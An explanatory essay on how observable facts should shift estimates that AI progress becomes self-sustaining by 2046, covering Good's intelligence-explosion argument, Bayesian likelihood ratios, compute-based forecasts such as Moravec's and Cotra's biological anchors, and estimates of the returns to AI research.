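# Which observable facts should change estimates of self-optimising AI within a decade or two

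## Self-optimising AI and what makes a fact count as evidence

Self-optimising AI, which researchers also call recursive self-improvement, is AI that improves itself or its successors, so that each gain helps to produce the next. Hardly anyone doubts that software can help to build better software, but forecasters disagree about whether these gains will compound strongly enough within ten or twenty years to make AI progress keep accelerating. They disagree almost as much about which facts would help them find out.

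In a 2011 thread on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, a commenter listed what AI could then do (play chess, transcribe speech, cross rough ground) and doubted that any of it was evidence about self-optimising AI: "Do we even know what evidence we are looking for, would we recognize it?" Someone else in the thread, *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, asked whether the success of Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, should count, or the lack of 10-gigahertz processors, and whether a self-optimiser would be likely within ten years if the answer engine WolframAlpha came to manage its own code. These are reasonable questions, but answering them requires a clear hypothesis and a way of weighing facts against it, and one man did early work on both.

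### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject, Muehlhauser (2012) traces Good's mechanism to a 1959 paper and dates a related warning from Alan Turing to 1951.

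Good's short argument starts from a machine that already beats everyone at everything, so it has little bearing on a machine that is merely useful to researchers. It includes no estimate of how large each improvement would be or how long each round of design would take. Good did address the step from a machine as clever as a person to one far cleverer. He supposed it "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would be enough, but offered little support for that guess.

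Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. The failed prediction counts against his sense of timing, and much less against his argument, because its premises don't depend on the year.

### Four things that go by one name

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" very broadly. The term covers cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it, whether the gains explode or fizzle out. That breadth suits a mathematical survey, but it makes evidence harder to weigh, because almost any news from an AI company will support something the term covers. At least four different things need separate names.

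A self-tuning tool adjusts its own settings or code towards a target that people have set. A program that rewrites part of itself to run faster is an example, and WolframAlpha managing its own code would probably have been another. Such a tool may stop improving once it has found the best settings, and it may be no better at finding improvements than when it started.

AI that helps researchers is different from self-optimising AI, and it already exists. Ord's examples include AI that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which is the basic arithmetic of neural networks, and AI that writes code for new AI systems. People still choose the problems and judge the results.

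AI that does the research unaided would take over those jobs as well. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the odds at 60% or higher that some AI model will have trained the next one from start to finish by the end of 2028. He described a system that someone could ask to make a better version of itself and that would then do the whole job alone.

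Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up because of AI's own research, without faster growth in hardware or human staff. AI could do research without human help and still not produce this acceleration. Suppose each AI builds its successor alone, the first successor is 10% better, and every later gain is half the one before. The total improvement then levels off at about 21%, however many generations follow. If every generation is instead 10% better and takes six months to build, progress continues indefinitely but at a constant percentage rate, which does not count as acceleration here. For the rate to keep rising, the gains must grow or the generations must get shorter. Whether progress levels off, continues at a constant rate or accelerates depends largely on how much improvement each extra unit of research produces, which modellers summarise in a number called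 r.

The Axios article shows how easily the terms can be confused. It reports Anthropic's "early signs" that AI is speeding up AI research by helping researchers, Clark's forecast about unaided research, and the company's warning of a possible intelligence explosion, which Clark explained as AI systems suddenly improving at blinding speed. A reader could easily take the early signs as support for all three. They are decent evidence that AI helps researchers, since they are instances of it. How strongly they support an explosion depends on whether we would expect the same signs if no explosion were coming.

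### Why the hypothesis needs a date

From here on, the hypothesis is that self-sustaining acceleration begins by the end of 2046.

Suppose a forecaster gives acceleration a 20% chance of arriving by 2046, spread evenly over the two decades at one percentage point a year. News then arrives that a large programme of chip factories will finish early. The forecaster decides that if acceleration comes in this period, it will come in the first ten years, and now puts two points on each year to 2036 and none on later years. The expected year of arrival, if it arrives in the period, is now five years earlier. The chance of arrival by 2036 has doubled from 10% to 20%, but the chance of arrival by 2046 is still 20%. The same news is therefore substantial evidence for a ten-year hypothesis but no evidence for a twenty-year one, and two people who disagree about whether it matters may simply have different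 deadlines in mind.

People also need to state a spread of dates for when they expect AI before they can work out how much a decade without it should lower their confidence. One participant in the 2011 thread started from 90% confidence that AI was possible at all and asked how far that confidence should fall as years passed without it. If AI was equally likely to appear at any time between 2000 and 2100, seeing none by 2070 lowers the confidence to 73%. If the expected dates instead follow a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years, seeing none by 2070 lowers it to 17%.

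### Odds and likelihood ratios

In his paper on ultraintelligent machines, Good said that a rational person should take account of both initial probabilities and "weights of evidence" in every practical inference. He set out how to do so in another paper, *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, which the US National Security Agency dates to spring 1965.

The method begins with a prior, the probability someone gives the hypothesis before seeing a new fact. The next step turns the prior into odds, which are the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A prior of 20% is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or odds of 1 to 4. The fact then contributes a likelihood ratio: how probable the fact is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the two gives the new odds:

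new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the estimate, one below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. Turing measured these ratios on a logarithmic scale whose small unit, the deciban, is a ratio of about 5 to 4. He thought this was roughly the smallest difference in likelihood a person could perceive, according to *Anyone who doesn't agree must be a Marxist!*, a blog post on the history of the unit.

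Two invented signs illustrate the method, each starting from a prior of 20% that the hypothesis is true. Sign A is that by the end of 2030, AI agents run most of the experiments at the leading AI companies. Its assumed probability is 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.6 if it is false, because useful agents could easily spread without any self-sustaining acceleration. Sign B is that by the same date, some company's models have improved faster and faster for two years while its hardware and research staff grew no faster than before. Its assumed probability is 0.4 if the hypothesis is true, since the acceleration might start later or the company might not disclose it, and 0.05 if it is false, since a short-lived burst could look the same.

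| | Sign A | Sign B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if the hypothesis is true | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Probability if the hypothesis is false | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio if the sign appears | 1.5 | 8 |
| Estimate if the sign appears | 27% | 67% |
| Likelihood ratio if the sign does not appear | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Estimate if the sign does not appear | 6% | 14% |

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 possible futures contain self-sustaining acceleration by 2046. Sign A appears in 180 of those 200 and in 480 of the other 800. Acceleration therefore occurs in 180 of the 660 futures with sign A (27%) and in 20 of the 340 without it (6%). Sign B appears in 80 of the 200 and in 40 of the 800, so acceleration occurs in 80 of the 120 futures with sign B (67%) and in 120 of the 880 without it (14%).

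Observing sign A is therefore only weak evidence for the hypothesis, less than two decibans, but its absence would be strong evidence against it. Sign B's presence would change the estimate more than its absence would.

### Why expected updates cancel out

Before 2030 the forecaster does not know whether either sign will appear. Sign A has a 66% chance of appearing, which would raise the estimate to 27%, and a 34% chance of not appearing, which would lower it to 6%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their chances, is 20%. Sign B has a 12% chance of appearing, which would raise the estimate to 67%, and an 88% chance of not appearing, which would lower it to 14%. The weighted average is again 20%.

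Probability theory requires this of every sign, and the LessWrong reference page *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the rule's standard names, the law of total expectation or the law of iterated expectations. A forecaster who expects next year's news to raise their estimate on average should raise it today. The rule also implies that if a sign's appearance would support the hypothesis, its absence must count against it, at least a little. For example, if rapid progress in 2030 would raise the estimate, slow progress would have to lower it.

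The rule allows forecasters to predict the direction in which their opinion will probably move. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2023 essay on how beliefs about AI risk should change over time, calls the opposite view a common misconception. The forecaster watching for sign B should be 88% sure that the estimate will fall, but an unlikely large rise balances the likely small fall. The rule does limit the size of the moves one can expect. Carlsmith points out that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. If a forecaster at 20% saw a 60% chance of later being at 40%, the average of their possible future estimates would be 24% even if every other path led to zero, which is already higher than their current estimate.

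Checking for evidence is still worthwhile. Good attributes to Turing the theorem that relevant evidence, on average, favours the true hypothesis. Checking for sign B moves the estimate from 20% to an average of 35% if the acceleration is coming, and to an average of 16% if it is not. The forecaster does not know which is the case, and the two changes cancel when weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each case is.

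### Impressive events that change nothing

Suppose people who expect self-sustaining acceleration and people who do not both gave a 95% chance that a far better model would arrive this year. If it arrives, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate should not change. Carlsmith argues likewise that anyone who already expected much better successors to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, should not become much more worried when they arrive. He admits that his gut reaction kept shifting anyway, because seeing something happen feels different from expecting it in the abstract.

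Surprise, like impressiveness, is a poor measure of how much an event should change estimates. An event that both sides had given one chance in a hundred also has a likelihood ratio of 1. *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024), by the blogger Scott Alexander, uses the example of a terrorist nuclear attack, which he expects once every century or two. He would like to believe that an attack tomorrow would change none of his beliefs. His general point holds, but strictly speaking it applies in full only to someone quite sure of the rate. Someone unsure whether attacks happen once a century or once a millennium should lean towards once a century after seeing one.

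The probability of seeing a sign "if the hypothesis is false" is often misleading, because a hypothesis can be false in several ways. Suppose the 80% that the forecaster gives to "no self-sustaining acceleration" consists of 50% for steady progress and 30% for a plateau, in which AI more or less stops improving. Sign A has probability 0.9 under both acceleration and steady progress, but only 0.1 under a plateau. The weighted average for steady progress and a plateau is the 0.6 in the table. Seeing sign A raises the probability of acceleration from 20% to 27%, but it also raises that of steady progress from 50% to 68% and cuts that of a plateau to about 5%. The odds between acceleration and steady progress stay at 2 to 5. Sign A is therefore useful to someone who fears that AI has stalled, but it should not help two people who both expect continued progress and disagree only over whether it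 will become self-sustaining.

This is roughly what troubled the 2011 commenter. The chess programs and speech recognisers were real progress, but people who expected runaway self-improvement would have predicted them, and so would people who expected decades of ordinary engineering.

### Counting the same fact twice

According to Good's list, the likelihood ratios of several signs can be multiplied together only if the signs are statistically independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. This means that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning of one sign should not help us predict another.

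Signs with a common cause usually fail this condition. For example, sign B might appear at one company, and a second company might soon report the same pattern. If the two reports are independent, their ratios of 8 multiply to 64 and raise the estimate from 20% to 94%. But if the second company was renting the first one's model, the pattern at the first might guarantee the same pattern at the second, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The second report's ratio would then be 1, and the estimate would stay at the 67% reached after the first report. In an intermediate case, given the first report, the second might have probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.75 if it is false. Its ratio would be 1.2, which would raise the estimate to 71%. The ratio for any further sign should always be based on how probable that sign was under each hypothesis, given everything already known.

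Double-counting distorts a forecast most when the signs are weak, because weak signs tend to appear together. Five independent signs as strong as sign A would have a combined ratio of about 7.6, nearly as much as sign B alone, and would move the forecaster from 20% to 65%. But a single strong model release can raise test scores, lead the company to announce that AI writes more of its code, lead its engineers to say they feel faster, and prompt some well-known forecasters to bring their dates forward. Anyone who counts these as independent evidence will end up far more confident than one release can justify.

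## The view that computing power sets the date

Some forecasters watch hardware and pay little attention to model releases and company announcements. They expect AI to match human researchers roughly when enough computing power becomes affordable, and self-sustaining acceleration to follow soon afterwards. If they are right, the best evidence is the price of computation, the supply of chips and the amount developers spend on them, all of which are much easier to measure than intelligence.

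The history of AI supports this view fairly well. In the early 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec was trying to make a computer see in stereo and found it hopelessly slow. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, thought existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed only some theoretical breakthroughs. The computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million operations a second until around 1990. When they reached 100 million a few years later, robots began to do things they could not do before, such as driving long distances.

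Neural networks have a similar history. *Grokking bioanchors*, Epoch AI's 2022 guide to hardware-based forecasting, points out that many of their methods were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more computing power. It reports that computation had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while image-recognition algorithms had become only 44 times more efficient in roughly the same period.

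### How much computing is a brain worth?

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimates how fast a computer would have to be to do a brain's work, starting from the retina. The retina handles about ten images a second, checking each at a million points for an edge or a movement. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per check, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

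The last step assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per unit of volume as the retina. Moravec had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead, and got a figure ten times lower. Both his target and his dates kept moving:

| Date of estimate | Operations per second to match a brain | When the hardware could exist |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about 10 years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
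| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | In about 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | By 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | By about 2030, in a $1,000 computer |

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, made a similar calculation. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky written as an imagined dialogue, gives Kurzweil's 2001 figures as 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, available for $1,000 in 2023. That speed is 200 times Moravec's highest estimate. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, a 200-fold difference moves the predicted date by about 19 years.

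Moravec's hardware forecasts held up fairly well. Several supercomputers had passed his 1980s target of 10 trillion operations a second by the early 2000s, and Grace (2015) found that computing cost about three times what his 1997 graph implied, which is close for an 18-year extrapolation. Kurzweil expected a more powerful $1,000 computer by 2023 than was available that year. The larger problem for this view is that supercomputers reached Moravec's target and nothing like human intelligence appeared.

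Carl Shulman, a longtime AI forecasting researcher, objected in a 2013 online discussion that several of Moravec's hardware-based predictions about AI had already proved false. This is a little harsh on the early dates, which depended on crash programmes that nobody funded. People also disagree about what Moravec's 1988 book predicted. Yudkowsky thinks it predicted strong AI in about 2010, while its defenders think it predicted only a suitable supercomputer by then. Shulman later became more favourable, writing in 2021 that Moravec's methods looked pretty good given the difficulty of the problem, because AI was booming at about the right level of computing power, though years later than he had predicted.

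### Cotra's biological anchors

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reviews the most influential forecast of this kind, a report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. Moravec had estimated the computation needed to run a mind, whereas Cotra estimated how much was needed to train one and when a developer could afford it. Her target was "transformative" AI, meaning a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

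She began with six comparisons to biology, her "anchors". Each gives a range for the number of operations that training would take with the algorithms of 2020, and she weighted each by how plausible she found it. Epoch AI lists the middle of each range:

| Anchor | Operations to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: all the computing one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
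| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution: all the computing done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All of these are far too low | | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how much of a system's experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system was an improvement. A short horizon is up to about 17 minutes, a medium one up to about 12 days, and a long one up to about 32 years. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

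Next she estimated how much computation developers could afford. She expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. If better algorithms halve the amount needed every 2.5 years, the three trends together would double the affordable computation about every nine months.

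As a simplified example, suppose a developer can spend $1 billion in 2025. Cotra's starting price was 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2020. After two halvings in price, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, and $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶. Better algorithms make each operation as useful as four in 2020, which brings the total to the equivalent of 1.6 × 10²⁷. The medium-horizon network needs about 19 million times more, or 24 doublings, which take a little under 19 years and end around 2044. The cap on spending would push the date somewhat later.

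Repeating the calculation for every anchor and every year gives a probability distribution. When developers can afford 3 × 10³⁴ operations, most of the lifetime, short-horizon and genome ranges fall below that figure, as does half of the medium-horizon range. The chance that they can afford enough is then roughly 5 + 15 + 10 + 15 = 45%. Cotra's full calculation gave 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, reaching 50% in 2052.

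### How the forecast fared

In 2026 Scott Alexander checked Cotra's inputs in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, drawing on a 2025 review by John Crox. Cotra's estimates of spending and chip prices were close, so she had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. But algorithmic efficiency grew about 3-fold a year, compared with the 1.3-fold she expected. Training computation, adjusted for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with her expected 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of that gap.

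Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two or three years, partly because narrow benchmarks seemed easier to improve on than general ability. The actual halving time was about eight months.

This one error moves the date a long way. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a critical reply on LessWrong, includes training estimates for OpenAI's models taken from a chatbot's summary of Epoch AI's figures: about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, 5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and over 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5. After five years of threefold annual gains in algorithms, each operation in 2025 achieves as much as 243 did in 2020. A training run of 10²⁶ operations in 2025 is therefore equivalent to 2.4 × 10²⁸ in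 2020, which is already above the middle of Cotra's lifetime range. If that equivalent figure grows 10.7-fold a year, the medium-horizon network becomes affordable around 2031. Crox got 2030 by putting the new rates into a 2023 version of Tom Davidson's model, which also allowed for AI speeding up AI research. My simplified date of 2031 still requires the physical computation in a training run to grow about 2,000-fold from its 2025 level, so a shortage of chips or money could easily delay it.

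Cotra had already changed her own forecast in 2022, when she moved her median to about 2040 and raised her chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 3. Her main reason was that she had set a less demanding threshold for transformative AI, reasoning that an AI that could do most AI research would soon lead to the other capabilities. She had also found that her starting figure for computation per dollar was nearly ten times too low. Little of the change came from new events in hardware.

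By 2026 Cotra was reasoning mainly from what AI could do. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she gave a 10% chance that AI would take over all AI research by the end of that year, and argued from the length of the software tasks that AI agents could complete. Other forecasters kept her framework but stopped using the brain to estimate how much computation was required. The AI Futures Model, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revises, originally counted computation adjusted for algorithmic improvements, as Cotra did, but estimated the amount required from measured task lengths.

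With corrected inputs, the model gives 2030, which agrees with many current forecasts. Alexander counts this in the model's favour, but it is fairly weak support because many of those forecasts rely on the same trends as the model, so the agreement partly counts the same evidence twice.

### The unknown key and the unknown lock

Yudkowsky thinks better inputs cannot fix the method. In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be projected by extending a graph. Nobody knows how the brain uses computation or how a future AI will use it, and "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. The comparison sounds silly only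 because we know how differently brains and chips use energy, and he expects them to use computation just as differently.

He also proposes a check against history. If algorithms improve at the rate Cotra assumed, the techniques of 2006 should match any AI of 2021 when given about 50 times more computing power, which he finds absurd. A comparison of chess programs by the AI researcher Paul Christiano partly supports him, because no realistic amount of hardware would have brought the software of 1995 up to the standard of 2015. But hardware looks more important than software for winning the 1995 computer championship. Modern software could have won it with about 50 times less computing than the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than 1,000-fold.

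*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects to the averaging. Cotra's evolution anchor treats the average ancestor as a nematode worm, and the post gives this as a reason to doubt the rest of the method. Alexander argues that the extreme anchors cancel out and that removing them barely changes the result. The post compares this to an economist's growth forecast that includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of helpful aliens. Those assumptions might cancel out too, but they would still be a good reason to replace the economist.

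The defenders' best reply is that a forecaster can learn something from hardware without knowing how brains work. Shulman argues that computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers has grown by only a few, so the input that changed most deserves the most attention. Less computing power than an insect's brain has would probably not be enough, and the amount needed to re-run evolution would probably be more than enough. If spending is quickly moving developers through the range between those amounts, the next decade or so deserves extra probability. Cotra's model also had an explicit term for algorithms, which let Crox find and correct the error.

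Yudkowsky was right that growing knowledge would make Cotra's dates too late. He also expected a route to AI that her framework could not describe, and it is less clear whether he was right about that. GPT-5 used only about 2.5 times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement came from letting models compute for longer while answering. The LessWrong post describes this as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, while Alexander considers it too small to undermine the model.

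### Arrivals on trend and departures from it

Most hardware news should barely change the estimates of even someone who accepts the hardware view. People on both sides of the argument had expected supercomputers to pass 10 trillion operations a second, so the likelihood ratio when they did was close to 1. The absence of human-level AI in the following years was more informative. Suppose that in 2004 someone gave a 50% chance that such hardware was nearly all AI needed. They put the chance of still having no human-level AI by 2014 at 20% if that was true and 95% if it was false. Seeing none by 2014 should have cut their confidence from 50% to 17%.

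The same reasoning applies to future signs. The probabilities below are invented, and each row starts from a 20% chance of self-sustaining acceleration by the end of 2046.

| Sign, by 2035 | Probability if the hypothesis is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing prices keep halving every 2.5 years | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.06 | 21% |
| The supply of AI chips stops growing for five years | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 14% |
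| Spending on training jumps to ten times its trend | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 27% |
| AI does most chip design, and prices fall no faster | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 16% |
| AI does most chip design, and prices fall much faster | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 60% |

Reaching a price threshold on schedule barely changes the estimate. Missing one would change it more, but less than one might expect. If prices stopped falling for five years, developers would lose two doublings of computing power per dollar. That is an 18-month delay at the growth rates Cotra assumed, but only about seven months at the recent rate of 10.7-fold a year, because spending and algorithms now contribute so much of the growth.

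A halt in the supply of chips would be more serious, since money could no longer buy more computation. If training computation had stopped growing in 2025 and algorithms had kept improving threefold a year, the 2031 date would slip to about 2038. That would make a forecast that ends in 2036 much less likely to come true, and one that ends in 2046 only moderately less likely. Progress in algorithms might also slow, since researchers need chips for experiments, and the size of that slowdown would be a good test of the returns to research.

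A tenfold jump in spending brings the date forward by about two and a half years at Cotra's rates, or one year at recent rates. It may also indicate that AI is earning more than people expected. When Cotra scored her forecasts for 2025 on Planned Obsolescence, she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about AI revenue. Revenue helps pay for chips, but people who expect steady progress also expect useful products to sell, so the ratio in the table is modest. Spending cannot outgrow the economy for long. If it reaches its ceiling before AI begins to accelerate, computing power will grow more slowly, and the chance of acceleration in each later year should fall.

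### Chips designed by AI

AI that designs better chips seems to be the plainest case of self-optimisation, since the chips then run better AI. Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil, at a talk in about 2004, why chips would keep improving at the same rate if computers became as capable as people and AI could do the research thousands of times faster. Kurzweil answered that faster research by AI was what would keep the trend going.

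If Kurzweil is right, AI could take over most chip design while prices fall at the usual rate, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. If Yudkowsky is right, prices should start to fall much faster. In the table, learning only that AI does most chip design gives a ratio of 0.60 to 0.45, or 1.33, and raises the estimate to 25%. The estimate then drops to 16% if prices are falling at the usual rate, or rises to 60% if they are falling much faster. An announcement that AI designed a chip should therefore change the estimate only slightly unless the price trend is also known.

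Faster chip progress would still not count as self-sustaining acceleration as defined here, because the definition excludes acceleration that depends on faster growth in hardware. It would be evidence that AI can speed up a difficult field of research, and AI might be able to speed up AI research too. But this evidence may come late. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra guesses that within about four years AI could contribute more to AI research than all human researchers do. She expects AI to run the chain of mines, chip factories and power plants only after it has surpassed people at research. If she is right about the order, a chip industry that runs without people would be very strong evidence, but it would arrive after the acceleration had begun.

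## The view that returns to AI research decide the matter

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson think AI progress could accelerate even without more chips. They imagine AI that can do every job in AI research on a fixed stock of computers. Better software would let those computers run more automated researchers, or better ones, which would then improve the software again. But each improvement is harder to find than the last. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

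### Deriving the threshold

Eth and Davidson start with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. Each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before, even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

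If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes a month and a half, the third takes a little over a month, and all the doublings, however many there are, fit into eight months. The tipping point is an r of 1, where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. In the slowing example r is about 0.6, and in this accelerating one it is about 1.7.

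Economists write the same idea as a formula. If A is the level of software and R is the research input, then

growth in A per month = k × A^(1−β) × R^λ

where k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add when they all work at once. It is usually below 1 because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

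When AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, R is proportional to A, and the right-hand side becomes a constant times A^(1+λ−β). Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises as software improves only if λ is larger than β, meaning r = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of software multiplies the time to the next doubling by 2^(β−λ).

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes one month. If λ is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last, and the formula reaches infinity in under eight months. If λ is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last. Software still improves about 80-fold in the first year, but only about sixfold in the second. Someone who saw only the first year's total could easily mistake this for an explosion, so the useful observation is whether successive doublings are getting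 shorter or longer.

Nobody expects real software to reach infinity. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that computational and physical limits must eventually push r below 1. Ord adds that the formula can reach infinity only if the time to build each new generation shrinks towards zero.

### What past research suggests about r

Human researchers have supplied the research input so far, so r can be estimated from history. If software and research input have both grown at steady rates for long enough, r is roughly the growth rate of software divided by that of research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used more careful statistics where they could and covered five kinds of software:

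| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Only the logic programs have an interval entirely above 1. The same researchers got an r of about 0.25 for the US economy, so software looks like an unusually productive field. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists a later estimate of 1.9 for language models, with an interval of 1.1 to 3.2.

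The chess figure comes from the best data. Developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test each proposed change by playing games, which leaves a daily record of research effort and a good record of the resulting gains. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing 23%, so dividing the growth rates would give an r of 2.4. Fitting the whole history gives 0.8. The quick method was therefore too high by a factor of three, enough to put r on the wrong side of the threshold, in the field where the method was easiest to check. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises the results, gives the chess estimate the most weight and treats it as weak evidence against an explosion.

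For the other four fields, the researchers had only a single average rate of software improvement and a count of people publishing on the subject. Even more data of this kind would be hard to interpret, because people move into fields where progress already looks easy.

A more serious problem is that labour and computing power grew together. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), staff at leading AI companies have been growing two- to threefold a year and the world's AI computing capacity about 3.3-fold. Suppose software efficiency, research staff and experiment compute all triple every year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff gives an r of 1. But if compute produced half of the efficiency gains, researchers working with a fixed stock of chips have an r of only 0.5, and progress by an AI workforce with the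 same constraint would slow down. If the researchers produced nearly all of the gains, r stays close to 1, but the historical record would look the same in both cases.

### Forethought's estimates of speed and limits

Eth and Davidson's best guess for r was 1 to 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then made the adjustments explicit in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They began with the estimate for computer vision:

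| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also produces more capable AI, not just more copies | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other methods improve models after their main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers on which to find new easy gains | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find between now and 2030 | 1.2 |

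They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after AI takes over the research. That percentage depends heavily on judgement. The capability adjustment alone doubles r, and without it the same steps would give a value of about 0.6.

They also estimate how much faster software would improve when AI takes over from human researchers. Their scenario replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. They expect this to speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Answers from five AI researchers implied a factor of 10 or 28, depending on the wording of the question, and a simple economic model gave 15. All of these are far below 900 because so many researchers would duplicate work and compete for the same chips.

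The third estimate is how far software could improve before it reached its limits, which they put at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Part of this improvement would come from matching the efficiency of human learning. That would be a 10,000-fold gain if, as they assume, training the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10²⁸ operations and a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴. Cotra's middle figure for a lifetime was 10²⁸, which would eliminate this gain. The rest would come from improving on the brain with better data and better ways of learning, and they admit that estimating this part involves a fair amount of guesswork.

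Combining the three estimates, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% for at least ten years. Three years of progress in one would not show that r is above 1. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so a steady eightfold speed-up in software progress would deliver four years of AI progress in one.

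### Newer estimates and the facts they depend on

Using a single number, r, for the returns to AI research assumes that enough mediocre researchers can equal one excellent one. Tadepalli finds this implausible and splits the returns in two. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing produces on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Both need returns above 1. If only efficiency improves quickly, the work left to humans slows the research. If only capability improves quickly, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

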